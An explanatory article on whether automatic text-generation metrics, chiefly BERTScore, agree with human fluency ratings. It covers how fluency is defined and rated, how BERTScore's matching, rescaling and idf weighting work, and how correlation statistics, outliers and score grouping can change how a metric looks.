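# Do BERTScore and other automatic metrics track human judgements of fluency?

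## What are fluency, adequacy and an automatic metric?

Developers of programs that write text, such as translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, need to know how good the text is. Human raters can judge it, but they are slow and expensive. An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of a text more cheaply, without a human rater. Most metrics compute how similar the text being tested (the candidate) is to a human-written text for the same input (the reference). BERTScore is a popular metric of this kind.

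Metrics are close to universal in research on text generation. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. They also found that researchers tend to report general-purpose metrics as a stand-in for quality at large, without specifying which quality they mean. That is a problem, because a text can be good in one way and bad in another. Take this reference:

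"Josh will call Brian after work to talk about it."

And two candidates:

- "Josh will called Brian after work to talks about it."
- "Josh will not call Brian after work to talk about it."

Both candidates (the second slightly shortened) come from a collection of deliberately damaged texts that Hu, Gao and colleagues built for *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024). The grammatical error in "Josh will called Brian" leaves the plan clear, whereas "Josh will not call Brian" is grammatical but reverses the plan.

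Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, whether or not its content is right. Adequacy is how fully and correctly a text conveys the intended meaning; some studies call it accuracy or meaning preservation. The candidate with the broken verbs has high adequacy and low fluency, and the negated one has the reverse. The distinction dates back to at least 1966, when the ALPAC report, an American report on machine translation, measured "intelligibility" and "fidelity" separately.

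### One word, many definitions

Researchers agree on the rough idea of fluency but much less on the details. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019 and found that 279 of the 478 human evaluations in them did not define the quality being tested. Where a paper used the word "fluency", the team tried to work out what its raters had judged, and they ended up with 15 different meanings. Some papers meant grammar alone, some meant readability or resemblance to human writing, and many meant a mixture. Usage clearly varies, but the count of 15 is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about how to classify a paper, partly because the papers disclosed so little.

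*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a rubric for judging explanations, reviews how machine translation studies measured fluency and finds that raters, too, almost never received a proper definition. They were typically asked how far they agreed that "the text is fluent English". The project dropped fluency from its own rubric because the term overlapped with both grammaticality and conciseness.

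When studies give raters written instructions, those instructions differ most over naturalness. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) treats any grammatical English as natural and tells raters not to penalise simple sentences. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark, defines fluency as ease and naturalness, and penalises awkward phrasing that might suggest a machine or a non-native speaker wrote the text. *LingGen* (2024) adds "logical flow", which other studies would treat as part of coherence, but tells raters to ignore factual correctness.

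Another of the damaged texts from Hu and colleagues is "A call will be made to Brian by Josh after work". The sentence is grammatical, so a rater told to judge only grammar should give it full marks. Hu and colleagues still classify the clumsy passive as damage to fluency, because their definition also covers repetition and departures from common English usage.

The definition of fluency matters when comparing studies. A metric that is very sensitive to wrong verb endings but hardly at all to stilted phrasing could agree well with "fluency" ratings in a study where raters judged only grammar and poorly in one where they also judged naturalness, and neither result would be wrong. A grammar-only scale also becomes less useful as systems improve, because it cannot distinguish between texts that have no grammatical errors.

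### How people rate

The classic method is to rate fluency and adequacy on separate five-point scales. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used these scales at WMT, the yearly machine translation competition on whose data much of the research on metrics is based. The fluency scale runs from 5 ("flawless English") through "good", "non-native" and "disfluent" to 1 ("incomprehensible"). For adequacy, the rater decides whether the candidate expresses all, most, much, little or none of the reference's meaning.

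Ratings on these scales were inconsistent. Two raters who saw the same translation chose the same fluency score 40% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A single rater who saw the same item twice repeated the score only 63% of the time. Callison-Burch and colleagues attributed this to a lack of guidance, since nobody had told raters how many errors, or what kind, separate a 3 from a 4.

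They proposed ranking as a remedy. The rater sees up to five translations of one sentence and orders them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Agreement rose to 58%, against 33% by chance, and the work went faster. Denkowski and Lavie (2010) describe the drawbacks of ranking in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*. Conflicting rankings cancel out, whereas conflicting scores average to something sensible. Raters also have no principled way to decide whether a translation that drops a word is better than one that mistranslates it. Asking only which translation is better also merges fluency and adequacy into one verdict that no one can separate afterwards, so a researcher who wants a fluency ranking has to ask for one.

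*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2013 experiment on translation fluency found raters more consistent on a continuous 100-point scale than on a five-point one. WMT adopted the continuous scale in 2017, but only for adequacy, because an earlier study had found that fluency and adequacy scores largely rose and fell together. The official WMT scores from those years therefore contain no separate fluency rating, so a metric's agreement with them is not direct evidence about fluency.

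In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight each error in a text and label it with a type and a severity, instead of giving an overall score. A formula converts the labels into penalty points, so lower totals are better. In the version that Freitag and colleagues settled on, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment.

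Since every error has a type, researchers can add up fluency errors and adequacy errors separately. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, do so with a grouping that they take over from Flamich and colleagues. For three of their four language pairs it looks roughly like this:

| Adequacy total | Fluency total |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Grammar, spelling, punctuation |
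| Omission or addition | Awkward style, bad sentence structure |
| Source-language words left in the text | Wrong register, inconsistency |
| Segment too garbled to analyse | Terms inconsistent or unsuited to the context |
| Wrong gender | Formats for times, currencies and addresses |

The line between fluency and adequacy is sometimes a matter of convention. An ill-chosen technical term counts as a fluency error here, but the separate English–Spanish list puts "wrong term" under adequacy. A "fluency total" from MQM therefore covers more than grammar and somewhat more than naturalness.

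The ranking of the two Josh sentences depends on how severe the annotator considers the verb errors. An annotator who marks both wrong verb forms in "Josh will called Brian" as major errors gives it 10 penalty points for fluency and none for adequacy. The negated sentence has one major mistranslation, so it gets 5 penalty points for adequacy and none for fluency. It therefore ranks higher on the combined total, even though its meaning is reversed. If the annotator marks the verb errors as minor, the ungrammatical sentence gets only 2 penalty points and ranks higher.

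In practice, adequacy errors count for more than fluency errors. In the 2023 English–German data that Shayegh and colleagues analysed, slightly more translations had fluency errors (3,149 of 5,520) than adequacy errors (2,919). But the average adequacy penalty was 3.97 points, while the average fluency penalty was 1.99. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, fewer than one in ten translations had any fluency errors.

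### Why fluency needs no reference

A competent speaker of English can see that "Josh will called Brian" is faulty without knowing what it was supposed to convey. "Josh will not call Brian" has no such visible fault, so to check whether its meaning is right, a rater needs the reference or, if they can read the source language, the source text. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting rating experiments, requires researchers to record whether raters judged the output "in its own right" or relative to the input.

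Some researchers doubt that raters can separate fluency from adequacy. Callison-Burch and colleagues found such a high correlation between the two scores that they suspected the distinction "might be false". Denkowski and Lavie offer a more modest explanation. Raters struggle to extract any meaning from badly broken text, so low fluency lowers adequacy scores too. A reader might give up on the content of a sentence that begins "Can the US their occupation sustained", as one system's output did in the 2007 competition. Denkowski and Lavie add that a translation that conveys everything has to be nearly fluent, since small changes in word order or word endings can alter the meaning. When nearly every candidate is readable, their first point mostly no longer applies, and a fluent sentence can just as easily have the wrong meaning as the right one.

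Metrics such as BERTScore compare a candidate with a reference, which a human judge of fluency doesn't need. This comparison reflects fluency only indirectly. The reference is fluent, so a disfluent candidate will differ from it, but candidates also differ from references for many other reasons.

### The families of metric

**Word-overlap metrics** count the strings that the candidate and the reference share. BLEU, the standard in machine translation since 2002, measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises candidates that are too short. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, and lowers the score when matching words are in a different order. chrF compares sequences of characters, so "called" partly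 matches "call".

The Josh sentences show this weakness. Eight of the ten words in the ungrammatical candidate occur in the reference (80%), as do ten of the eleven in the negated candidate (91%). A simple word count therefore ranks the more fluent sentence higher, as a measure of fluency would. But it would rank a third candidate, "Once he finishes work, Josh is going to ring Brian and discuss it," below both because only five of its thirteen words match, even though it is fluent and has the right meaning. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a translation that turns "my most loved fruit" into "my most expensive fruit" differs from the reference by one word and overlaps with it far more than a correct paraphrase does.

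**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word in its context. Words with related meanings tend to get similar numbers, so "ring" can count as a near match for "call". BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. MoverScore computes how far one text's embeddings would have to move to match the other's.

**Models trained on human ratings.** COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict the scores human raters gave to earlier texts. What such a metric measures depends on what those raters judged. Shayegh and colleagues made use of this by training one model only on MQM adequacy penalties and another only on fluency penalties.

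Some reference-free metrics, such as CometKiwi and the reference-free version of MetricX, use the source text and the candidate. Others, such as perplexity and the fluency model of Shayegh and colleagues, use only the candidate. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Shayegh and colleagues leave out the source because they consider fluency independent of it.

**Language-model judges** are large language models that the researcher prompts to rate the text, usually with a definition of the quality in question. This is the only one of the five families in which the researcher can ask for a rating of fluency specifically. Hu and colleagues point out that BLEU and BERTScore cannot evaluate a specific aspect of quality. Yang and colleagues found language-model judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, a larger share than used human raters that year.

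### Single texts, whole systems and correlation

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same texts, which is called meta-evaluation. They can do this at two levels. At the segment level, they compare scores and ratings for single texts, usually a sentence or a short passage. At the system level, they average the scores and ratings for all of each system's outputs, then compare the averages.

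The English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, from the 2020 competition, for example, cover 1,418 segments, each in ten versions, three by human translators and seven by machines. That gives thousands of noisy scores at segment level and ten averages at system level. The best human translation averaged 0.28 penalty points for fluency, and the seven machine systems averaged between 0.56 and 0.76. Averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings, so a metric can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to any one sentence. But with only ten averages, one unusual system can change the result.

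Researchers usually summarise the agreement between a metric and human ratings as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the texts that people rate highly also get high metric scores, near 0 if ratings and scores have no consistent relation, and negative if highly rated texts tend to get low scores. A correlation describes the pattern across many texts, and the metric and the raters can use different scales. A high correlation does not establish that the metric responds to fluency itself. If the fluent texts in a sample are also the accurate ones, a metric that measures only meaning will correlate with the fluency ratings too.

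## How does BERTScore work, and how can a fluency error change it?

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed BERTScore to measure whether two sentences have the same meaning, and in particular to recognise paraphrases, which word-overlap metrics miss. They did not design it to measure fluency, so whether the score reflects fluency depends on how a badly formed sentence happens to affect the calculation.

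### The calculation

BERTScore first splits the reference and the candidate into tokens. A token is a word or, if the word is not in the model's vocabulary, a common fragment of one. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa then turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train these models mainly by hiding words in a text and having the model predict them from the rest, so a word's embedding depends on the words around it. The word "home" therefore gets a slightly different embedding in "she goes home" than in "she go home".

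The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **x** and **y**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program scales every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so it only has to compute the product in the numerator.

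Next, the program matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. The matching is "greedy": every token takes its own best match, even if another token has already taken the same one. Averaging the best similarities over the *k* tokens of the reference gives recall, and averaging them over the *n* tokens of the candidate gives precision. With **r** for the embeddings of reference tokens and **c** for those of candidate tokens, the formulas are:

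$$R = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{1 \le j \le n} \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{c}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le i \le k} \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{c}_j)$$

Recall is high if everything in the reference has a close counterpart in the candidate, so it rewards completeness. Precision is high if the candidate contains little that is foreign to the reference. The usual headline score is F1, which combines them:

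$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 lies between precision and recall, slightly nearer the lower one, so a candidate needs high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation because it was the most reliable of the three across their tests. If there are several references, the program compares the candidate with each and keeps the highest score.

### An invented example

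Suppose the reference is "she goes home" and the candidate is "she go home". The similarities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Reference token | she | go | home |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | **0.98** | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| goes | 0.85 | **0.90** | 0.86 |
| home | 0.83 | 0.87 | **0.97** |

The bold figures are the best matches in both directions, so precision, recall and F1 all equal (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.95. The wrong verb form lowers the score most because "go" and "goes" have different embeddings. The other two words also score slightly below 1, although their spelling is identical, because their context has changed.

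A second candidate, "she heads homeward", is grammatical, if a little literary, and means the same as the reference. Its best matches are 0.95, 0.84 and 0.85, which average 0.88. The ungrammatical near copy scores 0.07 higher than this fluent paraphrase.

Real translations can produce the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German–English translations from the 2016 WMT competition by human score and by BERTScore, and printed some of the sentences on which the two rankings differed most. "A majority of Republicans see Trump's temperament is not a problem" is clumsy but shares most of its words with the reference. It ranked 34th by BERTScore and 290th by human score. "In fact, several variables play a role" is a fluent paraphrase of the reference "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play". It ranked 446th by BERTScore and 30th by human score. These examples were chosen because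 the rankings disagreed, so they don't show how common such cases are, and the human raters were not scoring fluency on its own.

### Which model, and which layer?

The formulas don't specify which embeddings to use. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces an embedding for every token. For English, BERTScore by default uses the embeddings from the 17th of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers.

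To choose the layer, Zhang and colleagues computed F1 from each one, compared the scores with human ratings of translations from the 2016 competition, and kept the layer with the highest correlation. Intermediate layers generally did best, and the correlation fell sharply in the last few. Zhang and colleagues had expected intermediate layers to do well because earlier work found them better for tasks involving meaning. But the raters judged overall translation quality, so the procedure gives no reason to think that layer 17 is best for detecting a wrong verb ending.

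Later recommendations also lean towards meaning. The software's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *BERTScore*, lists about 130 supported models and advises users to replace the default with a version of DeBERTa, which correlates better with human scores on the same 2016 data. DeBERTa's developers had trained that version further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for another task about meaning, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

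Two papers that both report "BERTScore" may therefore have computed different things. A newer implementation, documented in modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, uses a different default model, ModernBERT. According to the instructions on PyPI, researchers should publish a code that identifies the model, layer and other settings, because updating a software library that BERTScore uses can also change the scores. With BERT and RoBERTa, according to the same instructions, the program cuts off text after 510 tokens, so a garbled ending beyond that point would not affect the score.

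### Why the scores crowd together

BERTScore can in principle range from −1 to 1, but raw scores from RoBERTa are near the top of that range even for poor candidates. According to the release notes on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages, good and bad examples get very similar scores, although the metric may still rank them correctly.

Unrelated sentences can get high BERTScores because of how the embeddings are distributed. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the embeddings in almost all layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have similar embeddings. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the average similarity between random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. It was between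 0.70 and 0.75 in the two most affected layers of a smaller RoBERTa model, compared with 0.13 for Word2Vec, an older kind of embedding that ignores context. BERTScore raises the score for unrelated sentences further because it picks the best match for each token rather than a random one.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by rescaling. For each language and model, they made a million pairs of random sentences from a large web collection and averaged the resulting BERTScores. The average is the baseline *b*, roughly the score to expect when two sentences have nothing to do with each other. The rescaled score is

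$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

and the same formula applies to precision and recall, each with its own baseline. A candidate no better than a random sentence now gets about 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. In the example on the package page, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83 for the default English model.

Rescaling makes BERTScore's numbers easier to read. It doesn't change their order or their correlation with human ratings, whether of fluency or of anything else, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another. With an invented baseline of 0.85, the score of "she go home" falls from 0.95 to 0.67, and that of "she heads homeward" falls from 0.88 to 0.20, so the gap between them grows from 0.07 to 0.47.

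Readers can easily mistake a high raw BERTScore for strong agreement. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used BERTScore to compare answers from five fairly small open models, released in 2024 or earlier, with people's replies to the same questions on Reddit. The raw F1 scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%, only one to three points higher than the scores of answers paired with replies to a different question. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend publishing such a random baseline alongside the score.

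The narrow cone may also hide grammatical information. Timkey and van Schijndel traced the high similarities to a few of the 768 numbers in each embedding. In the last layer of their RoBERTa model, one number accounted for 66% of the average similarity and a second for another 26%. When they removed the top three, similarities computed from the rest explained only 30% of the variation in the original ones. The numbers that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most influenced the model's predictions, so an embedding could contain evidence of a grammatical error that barely changes the cosine. It is uncertain how far this applies to BERTScore's default setting, because that uses a larger model and an intermediate layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that putting all the numbers on a common scale first largely corrects the problem, but BERTScore's formula doesn't do this.

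### What a fluency error does to the score

No term in the formulas measures whether the candidate is well formed. If we swap the texts in the invented example, making "she go home" the reference and "she goes home" the candidate, precision and recall trade places and F1 stays at 0.95. The correct verb therefore lowers the score as much as the incorrect one did. A candidate that repeated the faulty reference word for word would score 1. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) likewise interprets BERTScore as a measure of similarity whose quality depends on the embeddings it uses.

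If the reference is fluent, a fluency error can still lower the score by shifting the embeddings of the candidate's tokens away from those of the reference, as "go" did, or by adding tokens that have no good match.

The size of the shift depends on the language model. Hanna and Bojar review studies that recovered grammatical structure from BERT's embeddings, which suggests that a grammatical error should leave some trace in them. But they also cite work in which BERT's predictions often stayed the same after researchers shuffled the input words. Even a clear shift has little effect on the score of a long sentence, because the score is an average. Suppose an error lowers one token's best match from 0.97 to 0.90 and leaves the others unchanged. Precision falls by 0.023 in a three-token sentence but by only 0.003 in a 25-token sentence, where a few harmless differences in word choice would easily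 outweigh the error.

**Word order** affects the score only through the embeddings, since the matching step ignores position. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly with pairs of questions in which swapping words had often changed the meaning, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore gave a true paraphrase a higher score than a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing, so the embeddings capture word order to some extent. But the test is only weak evidence about ungrammatical, scrambled sentences, because it concerned meaning and both flight phrases are grammatical.

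Greedy matching does not directly penalise repetition. In "she goes home home", both copies of "home" can match the single "home" in the reference, so the repetition can lower the score only by changing the embeddings. BLEU, by contrast, allows each word or phrase in the reference to match only once. MoverScore also limits how much of the candidate can match any one reference word. When Zhang and colleagues replaced greedy matching with MoverScore's method, the correlation with human ratings of 2017 translations did not consistently improve. Those ratings measured overall quality, so the result does not show which method handles repetition better.

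**Extra and missing words** affect precision and recall differently, as two more invented candidates for "she goes home" show. In "she goes to home", the unneeded "to" lowers precision because its best match is only 0.86, compared with 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 for the three shared words. In "she goes", the two words match at 0.97 and 0.96, but recall falls because the best match for "home" in the reference is only 0.86.

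| Candidate | Fault | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she goes to home | Unneeded word | 0.935 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| she goes | Destination missing | 0.965 | 0.930 | 0.947 |

The stray "to" is included in the average for precision but not for recall. In the other sentence, the missing destination lowers recall but hardly changes precision, because both remaining words have good matches. The two sentences get the same F1, although one has a grammatical slip and the other has lost part of its content.

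Precision should therefore respond more to bad wording, and recall more to missing content. In one set of human ratings, precision did correlate better with grammar, and recall with meaning, though the division is rough. Some fluency errors are omissions, such as "she going home" for "she is going home", which lowers recall because "is" has no good match. Precision also falls when a candidate adds a false detail in perfect English or merely uses different words from the reference. But it may barely fall when a candidate reverses the meaning, as in the negated sentence about Josh and Brian, where "not" is only one of the eleven words in the average.

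Precision also depends on the length of the answer. Krishnappa and colleagues found gaps in precision of up to 0.63 standard deviations between their five models, but the largest gap was 0.09 after they controlled for length. A researcher who used precision as a stand-in for fluency could end up rewarding a system for the length of its answers.

### Weighting by rarity

BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight, on the theory that they contribute more to a sentence's meaning. The weight of a token *w* is its inverse document frequency (idf), which the program computes from the *M* reference sentences in the test set:

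$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}$$

Recall then becomes a weighted average over the reference tokens *r*:

$$R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{idf}(r_i) \, \max_{1 \le j \le n} \cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{c}_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{idf}(r_i)}$$

Precision works the same way but uses the weights of the candidate's tokens. In a set of 1,000 references, a word that occurs in 500 of them gets a weight of about 0.7, and a word that occurs in only one gets 6.9. The most frequent words in English are mostly function words such as "the", "of" and "to", which give a sentence its grammatical structure but convey little about its subject. Choosing the wrong function word is a typical fluency error, and with this setting it would lower the score about a tenth as much as an equally poor match for a rare noun.

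The weighting's effect on other fluency errors is less predictable. The program adds one to its counts so that tokens absent from the references also get a weight, which is the highest. A misspelling that splits into unusual tokens could therefore lower precision more with the weighting than without it.

Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little with translations and sometimes not at all. It made a clearer difference for image captions, raising the correlation between recall and human judgements from 0.89 to 0.92. They took this as a sign that people care more about content words. That is plausible for captions, but it doesn't support using the weighting to measure fluency. According to the package page, the weights also become unreliable when there are few references, and the setting is now off by default.

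Without the weighting, function words count as much as any other token, but their similarity scores may still be unreliable. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work that found cosine similarity unreliable for very frequent words. Hanna and Bojar tested BERTScore without the weighting and found that it still had particular trouble with errors in function words.

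## How is agreement between a metric and human raters measured?

A metric can look excellent or useless depending on the statistic that a researcher uses to compare it with human ratings. Take an invented example. Raters judge the fluency of four translation systems on a five-point scale, and a metric scores the same translations. The averages are:

| System | Human fluency | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
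| A | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 4.4 | 0.91 |
| C | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.70 |

The metric puts D far below the others, as the raters do, but it reverses the order of A, B and C.

### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

**Pearson correlation** (*r*) measures how close the relation between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. If *h* is a system's human score, *m* is its metric score, and a bar marks the average over all *N* systems, then

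$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \bar{h})^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}$$

In the numerator of the Pearson correlation, each system contributes the distance of its human score from the human average times the distance of its metric score from the metric average. Systems A, B and C contribute about 0.03 each. System D is far below both averages and contributes 0.28, three-quarters of the total. The resulting correlation is 0.99.

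**Spearman correlation** (*ρ*) uses ranks instead of scores, so it measures whether the metric and the raters rank the systems alike, however large or small the gaps. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

The raters rank A first and C third, while the metric ranks C first and A third. B and D each have the same rank in both lists. The squared differences add up to 8, so *ρ* is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

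**Kendall correlation** (*τ*) is based on pairs of systems. Let *S* be the number of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the raters, and *R* the number that it reverses. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{S - R}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Four systems make six pairs. The metric gets the three pairs that include D right and reverses the other three, so *τ* is 0.

**Pairwise accuracy** (PA) is the share of pairs in the right order:

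$$\text{PA} = \frac{S}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Pairwise accuracy (PA) here is 50%, the level expected from guessing. Without ties, Kendall's *τ* = 2 × PA − 1, so the two statistics give the same information on different scales.

**Soft pairwise accuracy** (SPA) also takes into account how certain each ordering is. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed it because a sensible researcher looks at whether a difference between two systems could be chance, as well as at which system is ahead. For each pair, they take the human scores of the individual texts, randomly swap the two systems' scores on some of them, and recompute the difference between the averages. They repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if the first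 system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and near 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. They compute a second p-value from the metric's scores and compare the two:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left( 1 - \left| p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij} \right| \right)$$

The gaps between A, B and C are small, so suppose the human p-values are 0.30 for A over B, 0.30 for B over C and 0.15 for A over C. The metric's p-values for the same pairs are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85, so those pairs contribute 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. For the three pairs with D, both p-values are practically 0, so each contributes 1. The average over all six pairs is 0.75. The metric is penalised less than under pairwise accuracy because neither the human scores nor the metric's scores clearly separate the top three.

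| Statistic | Question it answers | All four systems | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Do the scores follow a straight line? | 0.99 | −1 |
| Spearman | Are the two rankings similar? | 0.2 | −1 |
| Kendall | Do correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones? | 0 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | What share of pairs is in the right order? | 50% | 0% |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | Do the two sets of scores support each ordering equally strongly? | 75% | 50% |

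None of these statistics separates fluency from adequacy. That takes a further step, such as a partial correlation.

According to Thompson and colleagues, WMT used Spearman as its system-level statistic from 2007 to 2013, but Spearman penalises a metric for swapping two nearly identical systems as heavily as if they were far apart. In 2014 WMT switched to Pearson, which accounts for the size of the gaps between systems but is sensitive to outliers. Pairwise accuracy, adopted in 2021, reduced the influence of outliers but again ignored the size of the gaps. SPA replaced it in 2024.

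Pairwise accuracy is also coarse. For English–German in 2022, the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had only 11 different scores. BERTScore tied with two others at 67.0%. Its SPA was 67.9%, which no other metric shared. The human raters in that test scored overall quality, not fluency.

### How one weak system can inflate a correlation

System D alone changes the Pearson correlation from −1 to 0.99. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found the same effect in real data from the 2019 competition, where raters had judged adequacy, and reported it in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest, and including them hid most of the difference between good and useless metrics. Removing them lowered the correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the candidate with the source text, from 0.92 to −0.01. The correlation for BLEU fell from 0.97 to 0.81,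 and the correlation for YiSi-1, which compares embeddings of the candidate and the reference much as BERTScore does, fell only from 0.99 to 0.92.

An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. Most metrics gave one poor Gujarati–English system too high a score, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

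To find outliers, they measure how far each system's human score is from the median and divide that distance by 1.483 times the median distance. They discard any system whose result exceeds 2.5. In the invented example, the median human score is 4.35 and the median distance is 0.10, so system D's result is 15.8 and no other system's is more than about 1. The rule uses only human scores because a system on which the metric and the raters disagree is evidence about the metric and should be kept.

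The best figure to report depends on what the metric is for. The 0.99 offers some reassurance to a developer who wants to catch broken systems, but the −1 is a reason for concern if the choice is between A, B and C. Still, three systems are far too few to establish that a metric is reliably wrong. In the German–English data, BLEU and chrF correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation dropped to −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

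Outliers have a limited effect on pairwise accuracy, since one system among 22 appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs. But Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) find in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* that a metric's SPA score still depends on whether the systems in WMT's data differ more in adequacy or in fluency. They describe these systems as a small, filtered sample that changes greatly between years and language pairs.

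### Grouping the scores of single texts

At the segment level, every system has a score for every input, so there is a choice of which scores to compare with which. Suppose the averages for A, B and C came from just two sentences, one easy to translate and one hard:

| System | Easy: human | Easy: metric | Hard: human | Hard: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 0.95 | 4.1 | 0.85 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.0 | 0.86 |
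| C | 4.7 | 0.97 | 3.9 | 0.87 |

If *i* stands for one of *N* systems and *j* for one of *M* inputs, there are three common ways to compute a correlation:

$$\text{Pooled} = \text{corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{\text{all } i,j}\big)$$

$$\text{By input} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{i=1}^{N}\big) \qquad \text{By system} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{corr}\big(\{(h_{ij}, m_{ij})\}_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

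Pooling all six translations gives a Pearson correlation of 0.93. Grouping by input compares the three translations of each sentence and gives −1. Grouping by system compares each system's two translations and gives +1. The metric correctly scores the hard sentence lower, but it ranks the translations of each sentence in the reverse of the human order.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) explains why pooling hides this. The Pearson correlation between metric and human scores equals the correlation between their score differences across all pairs of translations. Pooling therefore includes comparisons between translations of different sentences, which in a large data set far outnumber comparisons between translations of the same sentence.

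Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by training metrics on deliberately incomplete information. One used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. Another used only the candidate. These are some of the Pearson correlations with overall MQM scores for Chinese–English in 2023:

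| Metric | Pooled | By input | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text only | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.561 |
| Candidate only | 0.580 | 0.201 | 0.578 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 | 0.345 |
| BERTScore | 0.236 | 0.309 | 0.186 |

With pooled scores, a program given only the source sentences, not the translations, did more than twice as well as BERTScore. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to recognise them, for instance by their length. Perrella and colleagues suspect that leading metrics do this too. Scores from XCOMET-Ensemble, the best metric in that year's competition, correlated more strongly with the source-only program's scores (0.75) than with the human ratings (0.65). BERTScore is not trained on ratings, so it cannot learn this shortcut, and it does best when the scores are grouped by input.

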